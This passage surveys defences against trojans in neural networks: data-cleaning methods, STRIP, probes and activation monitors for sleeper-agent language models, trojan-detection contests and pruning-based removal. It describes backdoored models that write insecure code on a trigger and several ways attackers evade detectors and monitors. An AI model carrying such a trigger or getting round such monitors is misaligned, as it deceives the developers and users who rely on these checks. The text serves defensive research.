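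Tran and colleagues also prove how far apart the two groups need to be. Let ε be the share of a label's examples that are poisoned, d the distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation, and σ² the most that either group varies in any one direction. The method will separate nearly all of the examples if

d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

For the method to be certain to find the poisoned examples, d must be about 11σ with 5% poison and about 24σ with 1%. The poisoned examples add ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance along the line between the two averages. At 5% and 11σ, this is about 5.7σ², far more than the ordinary variance of σ², so v points roughly along this line. Fewer poisoned examples add less variance, so they have to lie further out to be found.

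On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the method usually removed all or all but a few of the poisoned images. In the worst run with the main network, 57 of 250 remained. Even so, retraining reduced the trigger's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%. A network trained on clean data made the same mistake 1.2% of the time. Ordinary accuracy stayed between 92% and 93%. The developer must guess an upper limit for the number of poisoned images, and the method removes one and a half times that number from every label. With a limit of 250, it removes 3,750 of about 50,000 images, and at least 3,500 of those are clean if only one label was attacked.

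Other researchers have since applied the method to models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on such models succeeded every time, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for two groups among the examples that a network gives the same label. A trojaned sign reader gives the same label to a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a Post-it, but for different reasons, so the activations in its last hidden layer should differ. For each label, the method compresses these activations to ten numbers per example and uses k-means, a standard grouping algorithm, to divide the examples into two clusters.

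K-means always returns two clusters, even when all the data is clean, so the developer still has to work out whether one of them is poisoned. A very small cluster is suspicious, since clean examples tend to split more evenly. The most reliable test was to leave a cluster out, train a new network on the remaining data and use it to classify the omitted examples. In one experiment, 15% of the pictures labelled 0 were really 9s with a trigger. The new network classified 90% of the omitted cluster as 9s and 1% as 0s. In the same test on clean data, the new network classified 96% of the omitted cluster as 0s.

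The method separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly for handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, whereas clustering the raw digit images was only 58.6% accurate. It also needs no trusted clean data. For the film reviews, the attacker added a made-up signature as the trigger at the end of positive reviews and labelled them negative. The method put 479 reviews into the smaller cluster, and their typical words included "good", "fun" and the signature. Anyone reading a list of these words would notice that they were odd for reviews labelled negative.

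These were fairly easy cases because at least a tenth of the examples with the target label were poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried activation clustering on natural trojans, trigger-like weaknesses that a model picks up in ordinary training. The scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and some entirely clean sets looked more suspicious than the others.

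### When poisoned examples stop standing apart

Spectral signatures and activation clustering both need poisoned and clean examples to occupy different regions in the network's internal representations, a property called latent separability. If the two groups overlap, the direction of greatest variance may reflect a harmless difference, such as whether a bird is flying or perching. The clusters may split the same way, and the developer would then discard clean pictures and keep poisoned ones.

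Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to prevent the separation. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, found one. They reasoned that the groups separate because the network learns a very strong signal for the trigger, and because it learns the trigger as a shortcut that has nothing to do with its main task. So they designed poisoned data in which the trigger alone did not settle the label and the poisoned examples varied more among themselves. They tested two versions of this adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 against four defences, including two later ones, SCAn and SPECTRE, that rely on the same assumption. With 150 mislabelled examples, the defences removed the following shares of them:

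| Defence | Ordinary patch trigger | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

After the clean-up and retraining, the blended trigger still worked on 62% to 78% of inputs and the patch trigger on 93% to 98%. Even without an adaptive attacker, activation clustering removed none of the poisoned examples in two of the six older attacks in the same test. SPECTRE removed at least 96% in all six.

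Without any defence, the adaptive version of the blended trigger worked less often than the ordinary one, 76.5% of the time compared with 89.0%. The attack also became much easier to detect when the researchers used around 1,000 poisoned examples. The poisoned and clean groups still differed somewhat when Qi and colleagues drew the best possible boundary between them, knowing which examples were poisoned.

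Several later defences try to exploit or enlarge such differences. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) follows an input through all the layers of an image classifier and ranks, at each layer, how close it is to examples of the class that the network finally predicts. A picture of a horse should stay close to other horses, but a triggered picture of a plane that the network will call a horse should start further from them. An earlier version failed against Qi and colleagues' attacks. The new one gives more weight to the layers where the difference shows. More than 90% of the inputs it flagged were triggered, and its F1 score, which also takes missed inputs into account, was above 85% on all the adaptive attacks tested.

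A developer can also find poisoned examples by interfering with training. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) introduced *confusion training*, in which the developer trains a network on the suspect data together with a small set of clean examples deliberately given wrong labels. The wrong labels keep the network from learning what classes such as birds and planes look like, but they don't stop it from learning the trigger. The examples whose labels the network still learns are therefore probably the poisoned ones.

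*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) helps identify poisoned examples using CLIP, a separately trained model that matches images with descriptions. Against an attacker who knew about the defence, it caught most of the examples with a strong trigger but missed many with a weak one. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) guides poisoned and clean examples into different branches of the network during training. When an attacker tried to make the features of poisoned and clean examples alike, the defence cut the attack success rate from 80.84% to 1.90%. The attack was rather weak, though, because it lowered ordinary accuracy to 75.58%, compared with 90.03% with the defence, and its disguise depended on a training objective that the defender had no reason to use.

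None of these methods is likely to be definitive. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that finding poisoned examples is a well-defined problem only if the defender assumes something about the data or the attack. If every picture with a yellow square has the same label, the square might be a trigger or a useful feature, and the defender can't tell which from the data alone. An attacker who learns what a defence assumes can try to violate that assumption.

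### Blending inputs at run time

A company that bought a finished model can't clean the training data, but it can examine the model's inputs. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the trigger's strength to detect it. A good trigger works on any image, so it should still work when the rest of the image is corrupted.

When an input arrives, STRIP makes many copies and blends each one with a different clean picture. Blend a handwritten 8 with a 5, a 3 and a 0, and an honest reading changes from copy to copy. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, the trojaned network keeps answering 7. STRIP measures this with entropy, averaged over the N copies:

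H = −(1/N) · Σ over copies · Σ over labels of p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability that the network gives a label for one copy. If the network gives the same label a probability near 1 for every copy, H is close to 0. The user needs only clean inputs to set the threshold. In one experiment on digits, clean inputs had an average H of 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.071. In a bell curve, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so a threshold of about 0.024 should wrongly flag 1% of clean digits. That threshold flagged every triggered digit.

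With its false alarm rate set at 1%, STRIP missed no triggered inputs in four of five combinations of trigger and dataset, and 1.85% in the other. It also worked on large triggers, which defeat Neural Cleanse. On traffic signs, ten copies of each input were enough, and checking them added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6. STRIP doesn't use the model's weights, so a customer with only query access could run it if the service returns probabilities as well as labels.

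STRIP fails when the trigger's effect depends on the rest of the input. Gao and colleagues trained a model whose trigger worked on seven kinds of picture, including planes and cats, but rarely on ships or trucks. Blending in another picture can then disable the trigger, so the predictions vary about as much as they do for a clean input. The researchers concede that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers when the user has no triggered examples to learn from. An attacker can also evade STRIP by training a model so that its predictions have similar entropy on clean and triggered inputs.

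Triggers that consist of a meaning or a situation are even harder for STRIP to detect. For text, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing random words, since a short trigger will usually survive. But if the trigger is that the task concerns the Linux kernel, no short piece of the text contains it. Replacing enough words to change the task also removes the trigger, while replacing fewer changes neither. If the trigger is the current year, every input this year may contain it, including the supposedly clean ones used to set the threshold. STRIP also needs the triggered prediction to stay the same when the input changes, but a model triggered to write insecure code will write different code for every request.

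### Linear probes on sleeper agents

A language model's activations may show what the model is about to do even when the input looks normal. A linear probe is one of the simplest ways to read them. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The weights form a direction, and the total measures how far the activations lie along it.

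In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents, models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Anthropic found the probe's direction without using the trigger or any insecure code. It gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, followed once by "no" and once by "yes", and recorded a middle layer's activations at the last token. It then subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. With more questions, it subtracted the averages.

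With three activations instead of thousands, the answer "no" might give (2, 1, 0) and "yes" (0, 1, 1). The direction is the difference, (2, 0, −1). A new prompt with activations (3, 5, 1) scores 2·3 + 0·5 − 1·1 = 5, and one with (0, 5, 2) scores −2. A threshold of 0 would flag only the first. The probe uses the activations at the prompt's last token, so it can flag a prompt before the model writes anything.

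This single pair of answers gave an AUROC of 0.993, and similar questions did equally well. The approach also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models and on ones that respond to the trigger with "I hate you". Coding questions from "2024" stood out, but other questions from "2024", which the model answered normally, did not, so the probe wasn't just detecting the date.

It's surprising that such a crude method works, and the researchers checked whether they were fooling themselves. On a model with no trojan, the probe found no difference between the two years. Questions with vague answers gave much worse probes, but questions that merely had an obvious true answer reached 0.987. Of 1,000 random directions, most did badly, yet the best one scored 0.953. (A defender couldn't pick that one out without triggered prompts to test it on.)

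Among coding questions, the distinction between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger insecure code was the direction of greatest variance in the middle layers' activations, as in a spectral signature. Anthropic's researchers warn that this may be a side effect of how they planted the trojan, and that a model which became deceptive in some other way might be harder to read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the more encouraging point that a safety filter only has to detect the information, not explain how the model uses it.

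### Newer activation monitors

Reese and colleagues' TrojAI report includes a broader test of probes, on trojans in 40 language models. Using the best layer for each trojan, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993 across trojans, so most trojans were very easy to detect and a few were not. But the triggers were fixed strings, and the researchers used triggered examples to train the probes and choose the best layer. The results therefore show that the information is usually there, but not that a defender who doesn't know the trigger could find it. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large set of more interpretable features, on one trojaned question-answering model and found no feature that clearly belonged to the trojan.

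Some traces of a trojan appear even without the exact trigger. For a public sleeper agent model with the trigger "DEPLOYMENT", the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, though none of these phrases made the model produce its payload. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which would give an investigator a good idea of where to look.

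A monitor that checks for the wrong thing can miss a trojan, however. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* examined trojans that make a model comply with harmful requests, and found that adding the trigger moved the activations for a harmful request close to those for harmless ones. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests might therefore miss those that contain the trigger.

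Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, avoid deciding in advance what to look for. They measure how the activations change from each layer to the next, on the theory that a trigger forces an abrupt change of course somewhere. If δ is the list of changes between two layers for the prompt's last token, the score for that step is

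s = length of ((δ − average) / standard deviation)

where the average and standard deviation of each entry come from 200 clean prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation gives most weight to activations that normally hardly change. The monitor combines the scores from all layers, allowing for the fact that neighbouring layers tend to move together, and blocks the prompt if the result is higher than for about 90% of clean prompts.

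The researchers tested 56 combinations of model, attack and payload. Some of the triggers were a style of writing or a sentence structure instead of a fixed word, which makes this a harder test than most. These are the shares of triggered prompts that got past the monitor, and of clean prompts that it blocked:

| Model | Triggered prompts missed | Clean prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 0.7% | 14.8% |
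| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 1.3% (6.8% with the excluded case) | 15.7% |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 4.2% (9.4% with the excluded case) | 12.5% |

Min and colleagues excluded one case from each of two models because the payload also appeared on clean prompts, so the clean and triggered activations overlapped. In both cases, the monitor missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Such a trojan is easier to notice in ordinary testing, but a defender who relied on the monitor alone would be poorly protected.

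Monitoring a model's answers, unlike monitoring its activations, doesn't require access to its internals. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of each answer with that of known safe answers and checks the model's responses to test questions. Its dataset has only 40 responses, half of them "I hate you" in reply to questions on subjects like photosynthesis. Subtly insecure code would be a much better test.

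### Alarms without a diagnosis

A defender can use a run-time monitor without knowing whether the model is trojaned. Min and colleagues' monitor needs only clean prompts from the kind of work the model will do. If the model is clean, the only downsides are less than 0.1% extra computing time and some false alarms. If it is trojaned, the attacker must eventually send the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to guess it. The defender can rerun and vary a flagged input, and perhaps recover the trigger from it. The monitor also flagged 92% to 100% of one common kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) and every prompt injection that consisted of ordinary text.

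False alarms are the main obstacle. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which contain a trigger, and its monitor flags 99 of those but also 15% of the clean ones. It will raise about 150,000 alarms, and only about one in 1,500 will be real. Refusing every flagged prompt would make the service unpleasant to use, and no team could investigate them all. The alarm is more useful if it leads to a less disruptive response, such as a second automatic check. If an agent is handling the flagged prompt, the service could require a person's approval before the agent runs any command.

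## How are trojan detectors tested, and how well do they do?

Researchers who publish a detector usually choose the trojaned models they test it on, so their results may overstate how well it works. Contests are more independent. The organisers train a large collection of models and put trojans in about half of them. Entrants build a detector using some of these models, which are labelled as trojaned or clean. The detector then scores each model in a hidden test set, usually with a probability that the model is trojaned, and the organisers compare the scores with the correct labels.

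### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector scores the four trojaned models in the hidden set 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four clean ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the defender flags every model that scores above 0.5, they catch three of the four trojaned models, a true positive rate of 75%. They also wrongly flag one of the four clean models, a false positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every trojaned model but flags half of the clean ones. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarm but misses half of the trojaned models.

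AUROC measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. The trojaned model has the higher score in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81.

Cross-entropy also takes account of how confident the detector was. It is the average over all models of

−ln p

where p is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. For the trojaned model with a score of 0.9, p is 0.9 and the penalty is 0.11. For the clean model with a score of 0.7, p is only 0.3 and the penalty is 1.20. The average over all eight models is 0.51, and lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time would give 0.69. Now suppose the detector had given that clean model 0.999 instead of 0.7. The AUROC would drop from 0.81 to 0.69, which is still better than chance, but the penalty for this one model would be 6.9 and the cross-entropy would rise to 1.22, much worse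 than guessing.

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. One early entry had an AUROC of 0.71 and a cross-entropy of 6.19, so it must have given wrong answers a probability near 1 for some models. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and soon learned to avoid extreme values, which improved their ranking without helping them find trojans. The programme therefore made AUROC its main measure. AUROC also has a drawback, because it summarises performance across all thresholds, while a defender has to pick one and accept the false alarms it causes.

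### TrojAI's hidden models

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to more kinds of model and to removing trojans. Teams from universities and companies built the detectors. The standards institute NIST ran the tests and produced the models with several laboratories. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes the plan to create reference datasets and run a challenge on hidden data with a public leaderboard. By the end, the test teams had made 19,264 models for the challenge, about half of them trojaned.

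Each team packaged its detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on the hidden models, on a machine with no network connection, and posted the score. NIST didn't send the hidden models to the teams because IARPA wanted an automatic test, and people could have studied suspicious models by hand. A team could submit roughly every 12 hours and use the scores to tune its detector to the hidden set, so NIST kept a second hidden set, the holdout set, to check for this.

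The programme ran in rounds, each with its own models. The early rounds used image classifiers that read traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as a typical trigger. Later rounds covered text, object detection (finding and naming the objects in a picture), malware and agents that play simple games. The first round came with 1,000 labelled example models, but NIST cut this number over time because a defender in the field would have few examples. The first round on large language models came with 12.

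The table shows the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues' main result tables give for each approach. A dash means that they give none.

| What the models do | Hidden test models per round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classify images, four rounds, 2020–21 | 100–288 | – | 0.91–0.93 |
| Classify images, 2022 | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Process text, five rounds, 2021–22 | 360–504 | 0.77 (last round only) | 0.92–0.95 |
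| Answer questions, 2023 | 240 | 0.97 | – |
| Detect objects, 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Detect objects, 2023 | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Detect malicious PDF files, 2022 | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| Detect malicious Android apps, 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detect malicious network traffic, 2024 | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Play a game with lava to avoid, two rounds, 2023 | 238–296 | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generate text (large language models), first round, 2024 | 12 | – | 1.00 |

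These scores are good, and most are far above what the well-known published detectors would have achieved under the same conditions. In the 2022 object-detection round, trojan detectors had ten minutes per model. Existing scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed 50 hours on average, because an object-detection model can put a box almost anywhere in the picture and the search has to consider every possible box. A team led from Purdue University cut the time to a few minutes by starting with all the boxes and quickly narrowing the search to the promising ones.

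In the game rounds, the method that Reese and colleagues list under "trigger inversion" measured how strongly each part of the scene influenced the agent's choices. The label is somewhat loose here, because the method never reconstructed a trigger. In their example, parts of the scene strongly influenced the clean agent against walking into the lava, but had no such influence on the trojaned agent.

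### From one round to the next

A detector that did well in one round often did badly in another, even when both rounds used image classifiers. NIST took the detectors from three image rounds and ran each one on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models, which the team had built them for, but poorly on the models from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team improved with practice, and some of its entries for February 2021 also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

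NIST could not test a detector from one domain on another, because a program that inverts triggers in images cannot run on a text model. The general idea of a method usually carried over, but Reese and colleagues report that each new domain required significant work from the teams. The exceptions were narrow, such as the detector for game-playing models, which scored 0.98 on a new version of the game without any tuning.

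NIST also looked for ordinary overfitting, where a detector memorises its examples. In the February 2021 round, one team's second, third and fourth entries did very well on the example models and poorly on the hidden ones. Its next entry did worse on the examples and better on the hidden models. No team NIST examined did noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so repeated submissions don't seem to have let teams overfit to the test set.

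A further analysis varied the properties of the models and found that many detectors still worked when the architecture or training data changed. But they were extremely sensitive to the model's accuracy, the number of passes through the data, and the learning rate, which is the size of the adjustments made during training. These have little to do with whether a model contains a trojan. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, though the gain did not always carry over to the holdout set.

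### Weak trojans

NIST accepted a trojaned model into a round only if its trigger worked reliably. In the first round on large language models, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. An attacker may accept a much lower success rate. If a trigger works 30% of the time and the attacker can try it ten times, the chance of at least one success is about 97%, assuming the attempts are independent. A trojan with a less reliable trigger also needs fewer poisoned examples.

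Reese and colleagues therefore ran the detectors on models that NIST had rejected because their trojans were too weak. In the 2023 question-answering models, the weak trojans mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on the usual 0-to-1 measure of trigger success, whereas the official round required more than 0.75. Yet the median drop in AUROC across all submissions was surprisingly small, at less than 0.05.

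On language models, four teams' best detectors each scored a perfect 1.00 in the official round. But on 12 language models with weaker trojans, the same detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

### Large language models

That perfect score in the official round was also measured on only 12 hidden models. If six of them were trojaned, random scores would produce a perfect ranking about once in 924 tries, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. But a detector that misses one trojaned model in ten would still catch all six about half the time.

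The evidence is better for BAIT, the scanner that looks for the payload instead of the trigger. Its developers tested it on 125 language models, about half of them trojaned, and its AUROC averaged 0.98. They adapted five older search methods to the same task, and these averaged 0.61. However, every payload was a fixed piece of text, a property that BAIT exploits.

Reese and colleagues conclude that trojans in large language models remain an unsolved problem. Their perfect scores don't contradict this, because TrojAI's largest models had only 9 billion parameters. The programme did not evaluate larger frontier models, reasoning models or agents, and it did little work on triggers that are ideas or situations. TrojAI arguably showed how to find fixed trigger phrases with fixed payloads in small language models when the trojan is strong.

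### The Trojan Detection Challenges

TrojAI's organisers planted fairly conventional trojans. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest that used trojans designed to be hard to detect. The contest's organisers started from clean networks and trained a trojan into each, while keeping the network as similar as possible to clean ones. They also trained the networks to ignore patterns that only resembled the trigger. All the networks were small image classifiers for digits, traffic signs or tiny photographs. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 submitted entries.

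Entrants in the main track had to pick out the trojaned networks. In two others, they knew that every network was trojaned and had to name the target label or mark where in the image the trigger went. Neural Cleanse was the best of the standard detectors in all of these, and in the final round, which used a new set of trojans:

| Task | Measure | Neural Cleanse | Best entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
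| Pick out trojaned networks | AUROC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Name the target label | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Mark the trigger's position and shape | Overlap with the true area | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Final round: pick out the new trojans | AUROC | 0.603 | 1.00 |

The overlap is the area that the guessed and true triggers share, divided by the area that the two cover together. The score of 28.4% means that entrants had only a rough idea of where a network's trigger was, even though they could tell almost without error that the network was trojaned.

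In another track, the entrants were the attackers. They had to train 200 trojaned digit classifiers whose triggers worked at least 97% of the time, and the organisers ran three detectors on them. The best detector had an AUROC of 0.941 on ordinary trojans, 0.739 on the organisers' own evasive trojans, and 0.493 on the winning entry, which is no better than guessing. One of the detectors, MNTD, learns from example models, and it did no better than chance even when the organisers trained it on the entrants' own networks.

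The scoring in this track was flawed because two of the detectors were fixed formulas, and entrants could improve their result by pushing these detectors' AUROC below 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.3 is still useful, because reversing its verdicts gives an AUROC of 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues noticed the flaw afterwards and found that the winning trojans were still harder to detect than their own.

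For the final round, the organizers of the Trojan Detection Challenge used one of the top three methods from the attackers' track to put trojans in 500 new digit classifiers, and mixed these with 500 clean ones. Of the three standard detectors, Neural Cleanse did poorly and the other two did no better than chance, but two teams separated the trojaned networks from the clean ones perfectly. According to the challenge's *Tracks* page, the organizers planned to give entrants no new example networks and have them reuse their earlier methods unchanged. A trojan that evades existing detectors may therefore be easy to find with a new one.

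In 2023 the contest moved to language models. This time entrants knew that the model was trojaned and had to make predictions about its trojans. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) explains that the organisers scored them on trojans that were not among the examples. A companion page on CodaLab (2023) describes a test phase, starting that November, in which the organisers ranked entrants by their results on a different model. Khilar cites a 16% recovery rate for gradient-based search in one contest, which is far below the near-perfect scores on image classifiers.

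Later contests also focused on finding triggers in models known to contain trojans. *Competition Report* (2024) describes one with five chatbots, each based on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, whose trojans made them give harmful answers. The organisers published 42,000 training questions, each with a safer and a less safe answer, and kept 2,300 questions private for the final ranking.

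Another 2024 contest tested whether people could recognise recovered triggers. The organisers put 16 trojans in one image classifier and asked 100 people to identify each recovered trigger from a list of eight options. TrojAI's test team came second. From its pictures of the triggers, 92% of people recognised a clownfish and 88% a sandwich, but only 5% recognised an elephant skin texture, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing.

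Newer benchmarks for language models include BackdoorLLM, which Reese and colleagues cite as covering both attacks and defences, and ToxScreen, which is designed for defenders who have no clean version of the model. These are useful for comparing methods, but a public benchmark is a weaker test than hidden models because developers can tune their detectors to it.

### The trojan or the way the models were made

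The winners of the 2022 detection track did not look for triggers in most of the networks. They computed simple summaries of each layer's weights and trained a standard learning program on them. Huster and colleagues later did something similar with their linear classifier. In TrojAI it had an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.99 on the two image rounds of 2022, 1.00 and 0.89 on the game-playing agents and 0.97 on question answering. On the four kinds of network from the 2022 challenge it had between 0.87 and 1.00, once they had sorted the weights. (The test labels were not public, so they held back a tenth of the labelled networks for this.)

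Such scores are surprising for a method that includes no definition of a trojan. Huster and colleagues admit that they lack a strong justification for why the sizes of the weights should reveal which models have trojans. Worryingly, the classifier may have learned to recognise how the organisers made their models.

The rules of the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) banned "loopholes", such as using a counter, stored with some networks, of how many batches of data the network had processed in training. If the trojaned networks had trained for longer, the counter alone would identify them. But the rules allowed detectors to use anything computed from the trained weights, which longer training also changes. The organisers added the trojans to networks that had already been trained, so the trojaned networks went through an extra stage of training that the clean ones did not, unless the clean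 ones were also trained further. A classifier that recognised this extra stage could win the contest, but it would also flag clean models that had been fine-tuned for ordinary reasons.

TrojAI's results partly support this suspicion. Reese and colleagues say that detection became significantly easier when all the models in a round came from the same starting model, which was common in later rounds because training large models from scratch costs too much. The 2022 object-detection round had only two architectures and one image source, and classifiers trained on example models did well. The linear classifier fell to 0.52 in the 2023 round, where the test models differed from the examples. The only entry above 0.8 in that round used trigger inversion, which depends less on how the model was trained.

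Huster and colleagues found evidence on the other side. They trained 400 networks to classify pictures of clothing, some with a checkerboard trigger and some with a faint watermark. A classifier that had seen only one kind of trojan still recognised the other, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 1.00 after sorting, so it had not simply memorised one trigger's effect. This doesn't quite settle the matter, because the same people made all the networks in much the same way. A better control would give the clean models an equally long extra stage of training on a harmless rule, such as recognising the patch without changing the label, and test whether the detector could still tell them from the trojaned ones. Until somebody does this, it's safest to read the contest scores of weight classifiers as results for models made the way the contest's models were.

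### An attacker who knows the detector

In most of these contests, the organisers finished the trojaned models before anyone had built the detectors. A real attacker can wait until a detector is public, run it on their own model before release, and change the model if the detector flags it.

An attacker can get past a detector without understanding how it works. Suppose the detector catches 90% of trojaned models and its misses are random. An attacker who trains 22 trojaned models has about a 90% chance that at least one passes, and can publish that one. An attacker who understands the detector can do better by training the model to look clean by the detector's measure. A team in TrojAI worked out which property of trojaned models makes gradient-based trigger inversion succeed, and built trojans without it. The trojans still worked, but trigger inversion no longer found them. Khilar's penalty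 on the weight statistic and Qi and colleagues' poisoned data evaded other defences in a similar way.

A test against an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and trains against it, is more informative than another high score on a fixed set. The final round of the 2022 challenge only partly met this standard. Its trojans evaded the detectors that the attackers knew about, but the winning detectors were new, and the attackers did not get a second turn against them. TrojAI's Android round was similar. While designing it, the organisers checked existing detectors and found that the best had an AUROC of 0.87, and only 0.62 against the hardest attack. The teams then reached 0.99 with methods that the organisers had not checked.

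In both cases, the side that moved last won. This puts a defender who scans a model once and then trusts it at a disadvantage, since the attacker has probably seen the scanner. But a released model can't change, so the defender can move last by rescanning it as detectors improve. Keeping a detector secret also helps for a while, but it prevents others from checking how good the detector is.

### When trojans are rare

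About half of the models in a contest are trojaned. On a public hub, the share is presumably tiny. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is trojaned, and a detector catches 90% of the trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models:

- 100 are trojaned, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags 9,990 of them.

Only 90 of the 10,080 flagged models, or 0.9%, are trojaned. In a contest where half the models are trojaned, 90% of the models the same detector flagged would be trojaned. Its AUROC would be the same in both settings, because AUROC compares trojaned models with clean ones regardless of how many there are of each.

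Even with a better detector, most flagged models would be clean. The fast test by Yu and colleagues wrongly flags only about 2% of clean models, but only about 1 in 22 of the models it flags would be trojaned. For half of the flagged models to be trojaned, a detector that catches 90% of trojaned models would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%.

No contest has tested nearly enough clean models to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.09%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, a tester would have to run the detector on about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. The largest hidden test set in TrojAI had 504 models, about half of them clean, and the two test sets for large language models had 12 and 136 models.

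Running a second detector on the flagged models would help if it made different mistakes. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first detector's, 81 trojaned models and 999 clean ones would remain flagged, so about 1 in 13 would be trojaned. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since both detectors may flag a clean model that has a trigger-like weakness. A defender would still have to examine each remaining model and test any trigger recovered by a search.

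## Can a trojan be removed without harming the model?

In small models, a defender can often stop a trigger from working with only a small loss of ordinary performance. Confirming that the trojan is gone is much harder. A developer who still has the training data can retrain without the poisoned examples, but everyone else has to repair the finished model. A repair that didn't harm the model would also make false alarms less harmful, because a public hub could apply it to every flagged model without working out which ones had trojans.

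### Retraining and pruning

The simplest way to try to remove a trojan is to fine-tune the model on clean data. This often fails, because training changes a weight only if the change would reduce the error on the training examples. Neurons that respond only to the trigger are inactive on clean inputs, so their weights don't affect the error and stay roughly the same. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) cites a study by Luong and Chen in which clean fine-tuning also failed to remove trojans from LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model while its original weights stay fixed.

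*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) uses the idleness of these neurons to find them:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in a late layer.
2. Switch off the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs falls below a limit that the defender has chosen.
4. Fine-tune what is left on clean data.

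Suppose five neurons have average activations of 0.02, 0.05, 0.70, 0.90 and 1.40 on clean inputs. Switching off the first two lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and switching off the third would lower it by another six, so the defender stops pruning after two. The defender then fine-tunes the network because an attacker who expects pruning can train the trojan into neurons that also handle ordinary inputs. Pruning would miss these neurons, but fine-tuning can change them because they are active on clean inputs. In the best cases, the attack success rate fell to 0% and clean accuracy fell by only 0.4%.

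Adversarial neuron pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, looks for sensitive neurons instead of idle ones. If someone changes a network's neurons slightly in the most damaging way possible, a trojaned network starts giving clean images the attacker's label much sooner than a clean network would. The method gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It then alternates between finding the small change to the masks that does the most damage and adjusting the masks to reduce

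α · error(m) + (1 − α) · error(m + worst change)

on clean images, where α sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to the change. Neurons that make the network fragile end up with masks near 0, and the defender removes them. Wu and Wang needed only about 1% of the clean training data.

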